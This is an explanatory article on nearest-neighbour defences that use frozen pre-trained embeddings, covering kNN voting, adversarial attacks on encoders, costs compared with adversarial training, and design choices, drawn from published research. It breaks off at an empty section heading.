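# Nearest-neighbour defences built on pre-trained embeddings

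## What a nearest-neighbour defence is

A nearest-neighbour defence protects a machine-learning system by comparing each new input with a store of past examples. A pre-trained neural network converts both the stored examples and the new input into lists of numbers. The defence then finds the examples whose numbers are closest to the input's and uses their labels to judge it. Researchers have proposed this method for resisting inputs that an attacker has altered, flagging inputs unlike anything in the training data, filtering out corrupted training data, and screening prompts sent to chatbots. The method is attractive because it doesn't require retraining the network. It is less clear how much protection it gives, especially against an attacker who knows about it.

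### Embeddings and the vote

Each layer of a neural network takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list at any chosen layer is an embedding of the input. It is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension for each entry, and it often has a thousand or more entries. The part of the network that produces the embedding is the encoder.

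Training tends to put inputs that call for similar treatment near one another. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Generalization through Memorization* with the phrases "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote". Any English speaker knows that much the same words can follow both, even without knowing which words. They argue that language models are better at recognising this kind of similarity than at predicting the next word.

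The k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) rule uses this closeness directly. The defender stores the embeddings and labels of many examples in a datastore. For a new input, the rule finds the k stored embeddings closest to the input's embedding and predicts the most common label among them. A frozen encoder is one whose weights stay fixed. A post-hoc method is one that is added after training and leaves the weights unchanged.

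Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per picture, the datastore holds five pictures, and a new picture lands at (2, 2).

| Stored picture | Embedding | Label | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.5, 2) | dog | 0.5 |
| B | (2, 1) | cat | 1.0 |
| C | (0.5, 2) | cat | 1.5 |
| D | (5, 5) | dog | 4.2 |
| E | (6, 4) | dog | 4.5 |

With k = 1, only picture A votes, and the answer is "dog". With k = 3, A, B and C vote, and "cat" wins by two to one. If A is really a mislabelled cat, the larger k corrects for the mistake. But k can also be too large. With k = 5, all five pictures vote, and the answer is "dog" wherever the new picture lands.

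If we move the new picture to (100, 100), far from all five, its three nearest neighbours are D, E and A, so the vote for "dog" is unanimous. A bare vote ignores distance, so it doesn't reflect that the third neighbour is now about 138 units away instead of 1.5. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance, flagging an input as unfamiliar when its k-th nearest neighbour lies beyond a set threshold.

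### Attackers and what they know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For images, the attacker usually calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats, keeping the image close to the original.

An attacker's perturbation must stay within a size limit, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The l-infinity norm takes the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts every pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the l-infinity size is 0.1 and the l2 size is 2.8. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) divides the l2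 size by the l2 length of the original image, so a perturbation size of 0.06 in that paper means that the change is 6 per cent as long as the original image. Robustness figures from two papers are comparable only if the norm and the limit match.

They also have to match on what the attacker knows. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send the model queries and read its answers. Grey-box covers everything in between. In the grey-box experiments of Dubey and colleagues, the attacker builds the adversarial images using the classifier under attack but doesn't know about the defence around it. A nearest-neighbour defence also adds a secret that an ordinary classifier lacks, the contents of the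 datastore.

An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. NIST counts such attacks as white-box. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, treats resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient. Existing attacks were tuned against existing defences, so they may fail against a new one for superficial reasons. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

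The main alternative to a lookup is adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples as the network trains and teaches it their correct labels. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it among the most effective defences. According to NIST, generating the examples takes a lot of computation, and the finished model is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training also changes the weights, so a team that cannot retrain its model cannot use it.

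### Why neighbours might help

A criticism of softmax, the final step of most classifiers, motivates nearest-neighbour defences. Softmax raises e to the power of each class's raw score, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. People read these results as probabilities, but *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) argued that they are unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. The paper's network for reading photographed house numbers gave pictures of animals and objects an average top probability of 52 per cent, though none belonged to any of its ten classes. On an adversarial example, a network can give its wrong answer a higher probability than it gave the right answer on the original input.

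Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of the complaint for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the score with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. If two scores are 2t and t after a distance t, softmax gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is 73 per cent at t = 1 and over 99.99 per cent at t = 10. The result holds for almost every direction, provided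 that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values are bounded. It also concerns inputs far from the real data, whereas adversarial examples are close to real inputs, and Hein and colleagues call them a related but different problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that changing the network by adding a suitable extra class prevents the overconfidence. A bare neighbour vote has the same fault, as the unanimous "dog" at (100, 100) showed.

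A vote does offer evidence that a person can inspect. Papernot and McDaniel took a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known image classifier had labelled "basketball", and looked up the ten closest training images in that class. All ten showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became tennis players, mostly on green lawns. They guessed that the ball had influenced the first prediction. The neighbours came only from the class that the network had already chosen, so they could help explain the prediction but could not have contradicted it.

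Papernot and McDaniel also made a security argument. They reasoned that the pixels of an altered panda picture are still close to those of other panda pictures, so if the network classifies it as a school bus, some layer must have moved it away from the pandas. A defence that looks up neighbours at every layer should detect the change in the neighbours' labels. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to make the picture resemble real school buses at every layer, including the early ones, which respond to simple visual features. The hope is that such a picture would look like a school bus to people too.

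Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, called the data manifold. Dubey and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial changes push an image off this manifold, turning it into one that no physical process could have produced. If so, replacing the image with its nearest real neighbours should undo the damage, though that is also a hypothesis.

Tests of the off-manifold hypothesis have given mixed results. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but it also constructed some that stay on it, though these were harder to find. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that its approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. One difficulty is that nobody has an exact description of the manifold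 of natural images. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) avoids this problem by using artificial data that lie on a sphere, where a point moved along the surface is certain to stay on the manifold and keep its true class. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that much of the other early evidence comes from synthetic data or small image collections. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) adds that defences built on the hypothesis have a poor record.

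Even if the hypothesis is true of pixels, the defence may still fail, because it measures distance between embeddings, and an attacker can study the network that produces them. An unnatural image could still have an embedding in the middle of the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel knew of earlier work by Sabour and colleagues, who deliberately altered one image until its internal representation matched that of another. In practice, the defence depends on how much an attacker must change an image to move its embedding, and on whether a person would notice the change.

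### From an old rule to frozen foundation models

The voting rule is much older than neural networks. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea in writing to at least the eleventh century. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the modern algorithm in 1951, and in 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with unlimited data, the single nearest neighbour errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. Their proof assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the stored ones, an assumption that attackers violate. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors moved the vote inside a trained network in 2018, and a year later Dubey and colleagues ran the lookup against as many as 50 billion web images. Also in 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues attached a datastore to a language model to improve its next-word predictions, not its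 security. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, class the result as a form of memory, but it belongs with the defences because it also uses a frozen encoder, a datastore and a search. More recent work uses foundation models, which are large networks trained once on broad data for many later uses. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced DINO, a way of training image encoders without labels, and found that the embeddings worked particularly well with kNN. A kNN vote on a frozen encoder is now a standard way to grade such models, and *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses it on ImageNet. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) returns to the layer-by-layer idea to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that coax a chatbot past its safety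 training. It tracks how a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours change rank from layer to layer. Some uses of frozen encoders have had less security testing. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reported no known earlier work on whether systems that use them to spot defects from a handful of examples can withstand adversarial inputs.

### Which methods really leave the network alone

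"No training" can mean different things. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is strictly post-hoc, since it accepts a network trained in any standard way and changes only how the network predicts. So are the web-scale image search, the language-model datastore and the prompt filter in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026). The filter stores the embeddings of 13,811 unsafe English prompts and flags any new prompt that is too similar to one of them. Its encoder is an off-the-shelf model, separate from the chatbot the filter protects. The similarity threshold for flagging a prompt has to be fitted, but this changes no weights.

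Some similar methods retrain the encoder to make neighbour comparisons work better. Dubey and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier image defence that trained its encoder jointly with the weights for combining the retrieved neighbours. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares each prompt with a set of prototypes, or representative points. This method needs no separate classifier, but its encoder must be fine-tuned on each dataset. An ordinary classifier using the same fine-tuned encoder was slightly more accurate, scoring 94.43 per cent against 94.13 on one collection of prompts and 82.24 against 80.48 on another. The comparison does not show how well the prototypes would work with an encoder that had not been fine-tuned.

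The difference affects any claim that a defence needs little compute or maintenance. Retraining the encoder takes the compute that the lookup was supposed to save. It also makes the existing datastore obsolete, because the stored embeddings came from the old weights and the defender must recompute them all. If the encoder is also the model in service, its other behaviour may change and need fresh testing. A strictly post-hoc filter is easier to maintain. With the kind of prompt database that *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes, a defender who learns of a new attack embeds it and adds it to the store without changing the model.

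## What it costs compared with retraining

A nearest-neighbour defence requires computation for setup, storage for examples, extra time on every query, and upkeep. Its reputation for needing few resources comes from its setup and upkeep. It needs more storage than adversarial training and answers queries more slowly, because an adversarially trained network keeps no examples and is as fast as an ordinary network of the same size.

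### Computation to set up

To build a datastore, the defender runs each example through the network once (a forward pass) and saves the embedding. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and it repeats both passes over the whole dataset many times. Khandelwal and colleagues report that embedding their language model's training text takes a fraction of the computation of one epoch, or one round of training on the same text. Organising the 103 million embeddings for search then took about two hours on a single CPU.

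Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that an attack with K steps needs a forward and a backward pass for each step, and the weight update needs one more of each. The total is about K + 1 times the ordinary computation, or 11 times for K = 10. Over 30 epochs, that makes 330 forward and 330 backward passes per image, whereas the datastore needs one forward pass per image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step adversarial training, about seven times as long, which roughly fits the rule. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they note that one earlier group used 128 high-end GPUs for adversarial training.

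There are faster versions of adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack, and trains on the same batch of images several times in a row. Training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10, and the resulting model classified 46.3 per cent of attacked images correctly, slightly more than the seven-step version. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to a one-step attack that researchers had dismissed as too weak, but started it from a random point. With other speed-ups, training took about 12 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 12 hours for a robust ImageNet model.

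The faster methods are less accurate under attack. Wong and colleagues' method reached 46.1 per cent accuracy under attack, while seven-step training with the same speed-ups reached 50.7 per cent in 69 minutes. Using a larger attack step during training also cut their method's accuracy under attack to zero, a failure they call catastrophic overfitting. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a wider gap for the free method, which reached 46.1 per cent in 359 minutes, while full adversarial training reached 54.1 per cent in 998 minutes.

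For a small image classifier, saving compute during set-up is a weak argument for a datastore, since training takes only 12 minutes. The argument is much stronger for a foundation model, where even one extra epoch would take a lot of compute, while building a datastore takes only a forward pass over the defender's own labelled examples.

### Storage

A datastore's size is the number of entries, times the length of each embedding, times the bytes per value. ImageNet's 1.28 million images take about 10.5 GB with 2,048 four-byte values each, or about 1.3 GB with 256. Nakata, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage*, needed at most 5.3 GB for ImageNet's embeddings and labels. Keeping the photographs too, so that a person could inspect the neighbours behind a decision, took 152 GB.

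A larger encoder can work with fewer examples. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) compared three sizes of DINOv2, the successor to DINO. The smallest (21 million weights) needed all 1.28 million images to match what the largest (300 million weights) achieved with about 70,000.

Language datastores take far more space because they hold an entry for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles has 103 million training tokens, which would take up 211 GB at 1,024 two-byte numbers per token. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) reports about 200 GB. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes translation datastores of up to 6.5 billion entries, the largest of which would take up 13 TB at the same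 precision. The paper's method stores only a 64-byte compressed version of each embedding, which reduces the total to about 416 GB.

A defender can also shrink the datastore. In tests by He and colleagues, merging close entries that shared the same next word removed 40 per cent of the datastore and raised perplexity, a score for next-word prediction on which lower is better, only from 16.65 to 16.86. Halving the length of the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, lowered perplexity to 16.40 and made the system 3.6 times faster. Some more elaborate methods did badly. Grouping the entries for each common word and keeping only the group averages worked worse than deleting entries at random or using no datastore at all.

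### Delay per query

An exact search compares the query with every stored embedding, which a GPU can do quickly for a million or so entries. Nakata and colleagues searched all 1.28 million ImageNet embeddings in about 0.1 milliseconds per image, in batches of 1,000. This added 3.6 per cent to the total processing time. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the datastore, so larger systems use approximate search, which examines only part of the datastore or uses less precise distances.

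Hashing gives each vector a short code, chosen so that nearby vectors often share one. For example, the software can draw random planes through the space and record which side of each plane a vector lies on. A search checks only the entries with the query's code, so it misses any neighbour on the other side of a plane.

Clustering divides the datastore so that a search covers only the clusters whose centres are closest to the query. The search can therefore miss a true neighbour in another cluster. Khandelwal and colleagues used 4,096 clusters for their language model and searched 32 of them. If the clusters were equal in size, each query would need about 800,000 comparisons instead of 103 million.

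A third technique, product quantization, compresses the vectors. It cuts each one into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a small codebook. One byte can number 256 choices, so with 64 pieces and 256 codebook entries per piece, each vector takes 64 bytes, compared with 4,096 for an uncompressed embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers. The compression makes distances approximate. Khandelwal and colleagues lowered their language model's perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06 by computing distances with the full vectors instead. He and colleagues considered reading the full vectors from disk, but the system managed less than one token per second.

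Approximate search can miss most of the true neighbours and still return the right label. In *OCRR*, Grassi (2026) tested a method that links stored vectors to some of their neighbours and follows the links towards the query. It found 69 per cent of the true five nearest neighbours in a datastore of 10,000 entries and 23 per cent in one of 10 million, but accuracy fell only from 100 per cent to 99. The data were artificial clusters, in which a wrong neighbour usually still belonged to the right class. A defence can't rely on that, because attackers aim for the regions where classes meet, and one wrong neighbour there may change the vote. Missed neighbours also make the distance to the k-th neighbour look too large, so a rule that flags inputs by that distance will raise more false alarms unless the defender sets its threshold with the same approximate search.

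The table shows speeds in tokens per second with and without a lookup. The first two rows are measurements by He and colleagues, and the third is from *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (Tokarchuk, Troshin and Niculae, 2025).

| Task | Stored entries | Without lookup | With lookup | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 103 million | 3,847 | 277 | 14 times |
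| Predicting legal text | 19 million | 27,800 | 1,052 | 26 times |
| Romanian-to-English translation | 21 million | 75 | 12 | 6 times |

The slowdown depends as much on the model as on the datastore. Each lookup in the legal text added about 0.9 milliseconds per token, against 3.4 for Wikipedia, but the model for legal text took only 0.04 milliseconds per token. Batching can also increase the slowdown. In *Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2021), plain kNN translation with 32 neighbours took 2.3 times as long as the ordinary system when translating one sentence at a time, and 14.5 times as long in batches of 64, because batching sped up the ordinary system much more than the search. Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues found that searching billions of entries made translation about a hundred times slower.

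Engineering has closed much of this gap. *Faster Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2021) reports a slowdown of only 1.2 times with a hierarchical clustering method. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, made multilingual translation up to 5.3 times faster at comparable quality by limiting each datastore to a group of languages. He et al. trained a small network to predict which tokens needed a lookup. Skipping half of the lookups nearly doubled the speed and left perplexity almost unchanged.

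Skipping lookups this way is risky in a security filter. The small network's inputs include the language model's confidence in its own prediction, and an adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong. A filter that skipped the lookup whenever the model's confidence was high could miss the adversarial inputs it is meant to catch.

Tokarchuk and colleagues took a different approach and changed the embeddings. Language models tend to produce embeddings that point in similar directions, so clustering yields a few huge groups and many small ones. A query that lands in a huge group needs many comparisons. The imbalance factor measures this unevenness:

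IF = K × [(N₁/N)² + (N₂/N)² + … + (N_K/N)²]

Here K is the number of clusters, N₁ to N_K are their sizes and N is the total number of entries. Clusters of equal size score 1. Two clusters that hold 90 and 10 per cent of the entries score 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64.

The last part of the translation model was briefly trained with an added penalty for crowded directions, to spread the embeddings out. The imbalance factor for the datastore of legal text fell from 27.7 to 7.8. On the Romanian task, speed rose from 12 tokens per second to 53, reported as about five times faster, and translation quality rose slightly. The gains were smaller for small datastores, and with half a million entries the speed did not change. Some of the benefit came from the extra training itself. On legal text, training without the penalty raised the speed from 16 tokens per second to 28, and adding the penalty raised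 it to 40. The method is not strictly post-hoc, since it changes the model's weights.

Adversarial training takes time once, whereas a lookup delays every query. Shafahi and colleagues report that seven-step training took 4,638 extra minutes, which is as long as about 2.8 billion lookups at the 0.1 milliseconds each that Nakata and colleagues report. Wong and colleagues' 12-minute run equals only about 7 million lookups, which a busy service could need in a day. The hardware and datasets differ, so these figures are only a rough guide. Ordinary retraining can also produce a faster and more accurate model than adding a lookup does. When He and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on the legal text, it reached a perplexity of 8.61, against 12.64 with the datastore, and still ran at full speed.

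### Upkeep

Updating a datastore system means changing its entries. Geirhos and colleagues, who call their datastore a visual memory, added images from 64 new classes to one that held ImageNet, without any training. The system classified about 87 per cent of new test images from those classes correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.04 percentage points.

Networks that learn new classes by updating their weights often lose old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Nakata and colleagues gave several systems 100 classes to learn, five classes at a time. Their datastore averaged 67.9 per cent accuracy over the sequence, compared with 43.9 per cent for the best method that updated weights. But their encoder, CLIP, can also classify images by matching them to class names, and this method scored 56.6 per cent without storing any examples. About half of the datastore's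 lead therefore came from the encoder.

Deleting a bad example is just as direct. In one of Nakata and colleagues' cases, the system labelled a partridge as a ruffed grouse because several of the image's neighbours carried the wrong label, and removing those entries corrected the answer. But removing all of the roughly 130,000 images with doubtful labels, a tenth of the datastore, raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Geirhos and colleagues found suspect entries automatically by looking up every training image in the memory and counting how often each entry contributed to a wrong answer. Removing the 26,257 worst entries raised accuracy by at most 0.1 points, while keeping every entry but giving the unreliable ones less weight raised it by up to 0.5 points.

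Deletion can also protect privacy when someone asks for their data to be removed. Geirhos and colleagues point out that it works fully only if the encoder never trained on that data, because otherwise the data's influence remains in the weights. They also report that the flexibility reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, kNN on their DINOv2 encoder scored 83.5 per cent, while a trained linear layer on the same embeddings scored 86.3.

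Grassi's OCRR benchmark measures how fast a system recovers when users correct its mistakes. In the main test, the system starts with bank customers' questions sorted into 67 categories. Questions from ten unseen categories then arrive one by one, and the system receives the right label each time it makes a mistake.

| System | Accuracy on new categories | Accuracy on old categories |
|---|---|---|
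| Grassi's datastore | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| Datastore mixed with a fixed classifier | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Linear classifier, updated at each correction | 54.4% | 92.8% |
| Fine-tuned language model, updated at each correction | 77.1% | 10.8% |

Storing a correction took about 10 microseconds, while updating weights took 1 to 50 milliseconds. A datastore limited to 5,000 entries, chosen at random from everything seen so far, scored within about a point of the unlimited version on both measures.

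Grassi designed both the benchmark and the winning system, and the fine-tuning did not include old examples, which might have reduced the model's forgetting. The second row is reassuring, since a standard datastore method came close to Grassi's own. All the corrections tested were right, but in a live service a false correction would take effect as quickly as a true one.

All these edits work only if the encoder stays the same. If the defender replaces or retrains it, they must embed every stored example again, rebuild the search index and reset any thresholds. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough change in the incoming data may make it necessary to replace the encoder. Embedding the examples again requires the originals, including the 152 GB of photographs that Nakata and colleagues could leave out of everyday classification. A team that deleted its originals to save space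 must collect the data again before it can move to a new encoder, and a team that upgrades its encoder every quarter must repeat the full set-up each time.

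## Choosing the embedding, the stored examples and the distance

Anyone building a nearest-neighbour defence has to choose an encoder, a layer, a way to compress the embeddings, a distance, a number of neighbours, a rule for weighting their votes, and the examples to store. Dubey and colleagues varied most of these in a single system for ImageNet.

Dubey and colleagues' system uses a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, to compute the input's embedding, then retrieves the 50 stored images with the closest embeddings. The ResNet-50 has already classified every stored image, so the system looks up the softmax probabilities for those 50, takes a weighted average, and answers with the class that scores highest. It never classifies the input directly. They describe this use of retrieved images in place of the altered input as projecting the input back onto the manifold of natural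 images. Because the network supplies the probabilities, the defender can store web photographs without labelling them by hand.

The attacks on the system used ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard form of the repeated pixel-shifting attack, at a perturbation size of 0.06. The grey-box attacker used the ResNet-50 itself, and the black-box attacker used a smaller network, ResNet-18. Neither attacker accounted for the lookup. The table gives the percentage of test images the system classified correctly.

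| Stored images | No attack | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ResNet-50) | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1.3 million, ImageNet training set | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| 100 million, from Flickr | 61.3 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
| 1 billion, chosen by hashtag | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| 50 billion, chosen at random | 67.6 | 42.7 | 49.1 |

With the best database, the defence lowered accuracy by 8 points on ordinary images and raised it by 42 under grey-box attack. If all mistakes count equally, the defence would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 16 per cent of inputs were adversarial. A defender who considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake would find the defence worthwhile at a far lower rate of attack.

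A simpler defence, which averages the network's predictions over several crops of the input and needs no database, scored 65.2 per cent with no attack, 45.6 under grey-box attack and 51.2 under black-box attack. The defence using a billion stored photographs scored less than a point higher under grey-box attack, but 7.5 points higher under black-box attack.

Many of the remaining errors confused similar classes, such as labelling a golden retriever as a labrador. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter gains nothing from such a mistake, so Dubey and colleagues think these tests overstate the attacker's success. But their attacks were designed to produce any wrong label, and an attacker can aim for a particular one instead.

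### The encoder

Most teams will download a public encoder. An attacker can download the same one and calculate how each pixel affects the embedding, without knowing what the defender uses the embedding for.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, built a single perturbation that shifts the embedding of almost any image. They used neither the encoder's training data nor any data from the systems they attacked. In one test, they searched for similar pictures of traffic signs using an encoder trained with the DINO method. Adding the perturbation cut the retrieval score from 88.5 to 30.7, on a scale where 100 means all relevant pictures rank ahead of the irrelevant ones. A visible patch covering 3 per cent of the picture cut it to 10.2.

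Tailoring the perturbation to each image can do even more damage. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) changed each pixel value by at most 3 levels out of 255 to make the new embedding as dissimilar as possible to the original. DINOv2's retrieval score on photographs of Oxford landmarks fell from 84.5 to 0.5. Belousov and colleagues call a shared frozen encoder a single point of failure. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that one altered image could spoil both the classification and the outlining of objects, because both tasks relied on the same embedding.

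Defect detectors that score parts of an image by their nearest neighbours have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* measured the chance that a defective product would get a higher anomaly score than a normal one. With four reference images per product, a white-box attack lowered that chance from 97.5 per cent to 25.8 per cent. This is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because the attacked detector usually gave the normal product the higher score.

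An attacker can also choose the wrong answer. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, pick a "threat image" from the class they want the system to report. They then train a generator to alter other images so that their embeddings land close to the threat image's embedding. If E is the encoder, x the original image, δ the perturbation and t the threat image, the attack aims for

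‖E(t) − E(x + δ)‖₂ ≤ η, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where η is a small distance in embedding space and ε is the limit on the perturbation.

The attack was tested on trained classifiers, but the triangle inequality extends it to neighbour votes. If the embeddings of the altered image and the threat image lie within η of each other, their l2 distances to any stored example differ by at most η. Suppose the threat image's 50th neighbour is 3.0 units away, its 51st is 3.3 away, and η is 0.1. The altered image must then have the same 50 neighbours, and an equal-weight vote gives both images the same answer. In a dense datastore the gap would usually be smaller and a few neighbours might be replaced, but most would stay the same. The attacker needs no knowledge of the datastore, only a picture that the defender's system would place in the desired class.

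Across ten encoders, the attack produced the desired class 93.4 per cent of the time on one collection of photographs and 60.8 per cent on a collection of animals. Training the generator on animal photographs raised the rate on the animal collection to 97.7 per cent. The encoders were small and trained on CIFAR-10, so these rates may not carry over to large foundation models.

Keeping the choice of encoder secret gives limited protection, because Zhou and colleagues found that their perturbations also worked against encoders trained with other methods or on other data. The training method doesn't reliably predict how safe an encoder is either. The encoder trained with a method called SupCon was the easiest to attack with an added perturbation among those trained on CIFAR-10, with an average success rate of 88 per cent, but the hardest among those trained on ImageNet, at 67 per cent. A defender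 should therefore test attacks on the exact encoder they plan to use before building a datastore on it.

Retraining can restore much of the accuracy lost to an attack. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, tested classifiers built on eleven kinds of public encoder, using six image collections. On CIFAR-10, with encoders also trained on CIFAR-10, the attack of Zhou and colleagues cut average accuracy from 93.3 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The paper's defence raised accuracy under attack to 78.3 per cent and kept accuracy on ordinary images at 93.6 per cent. But it is not post-hoc, because it combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third that the defender trains from local data.

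A team that can't retrain the encoder can process each image before it reaches the encoder. Belousov and colleagues use dithering, which rounds each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With four levels per colour, DINOv2's retrieval score was 83.4 without an attack and 82.1 under the PGD attack that had reduced it to 0.5 without dithering. An attack built to survive such processing lowered the score to about 71. Plain blurring did about as well, scoring 82.1 without an attack, 81.6 under PGD and 75 under the second attack.

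Those attacks did not take the processing into account. Belousov and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about the dithering and estimated its effect on the gradients, and report that it still worked. Blurring should be easier to get around, since an attacker can calculate gradients through it exactly.

### The layer

Early layers of an image network respond mainly to edges and textures, and later ones to whole objects. Dubey and colleagues compared four depths of the ResNet-50, using the database of a billion images. Later layers generally gave higher accuracy, but accuracy fell less with early layers as the perturbation grew. A small change in the pixels causes only a small change in an early embedding. But early embeddings also reflect differences unrelated to the object, so the embedding of a dog on grass may be close to those of other things on grass. Dubey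 and colleagues chose a layer in the network's last block.

Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, found a steeper version of this trade-off. They ran the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors vote separately on each block of a CIFAR-10 network. From block to block, accuracy rose on ordinary images but dropped sharply under attack. When they combined two of the later blocks, the vote correctly classified 91.8 per cent of ordinary images and 0.06 per cent of adversarial ones, which made it no better under attack than the network alone.

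Their alternative, DAEkNN, changes both the encoder and the datastore. The encoder has undergone adversarial training, and the datastore holds an adversarial copy of every training image next to the original. At each chosen layer, one vote uses the original images and another uses the adversarial copies. If d_b is the distance to the neighbours among the originals and d_a the distance to those among the copies, the vote of the copies gets the weight

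w_a = e^(d_b) / (e^(d_a) + e^(d_b)),

and the vote of the originals gets the rest. With d_a = 1 and d_b = 2, the copies get 73 per cent of the weight, because they are closer to the input.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
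| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 92.2 | 0.06 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.4 | 62.3 | 85.6 | 31.6 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 98.8 | 0.06 | 91.8 | 0.06 |
| DAEkNN | 97.9 | 68.3 | 78.4 | 50.5 |

Compared with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, DAEkNN gained 68.2 points under attack on MNIST and lost 0.9 on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it gained 50.4 points under attack and lost 13.3 on ordinary images.

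Adversarial training accounts for most of the gain. An adversarially trained network without the adversarial copies still reached 46.7 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary network with the copies reached 13.1 per cent. The latter result is the relevant one for a team with a frozen encoder, and in that setup accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.8 to 86.0 per cent.

Wang and colleagues attacked with ten-step PGD, changing pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 80 on MNIST. The attack raised the error of the network's own output and did not target the neighbour vote, so an attack on the vote could well push the 50.5 per cent lower. The early-layer results in both papers are open to the same doubt, because the attacks targeted the final prediction and changed the early embeddings only incidentally. An attacker who knew that the defence used an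 early layer would target that layer.

### Compression and distance

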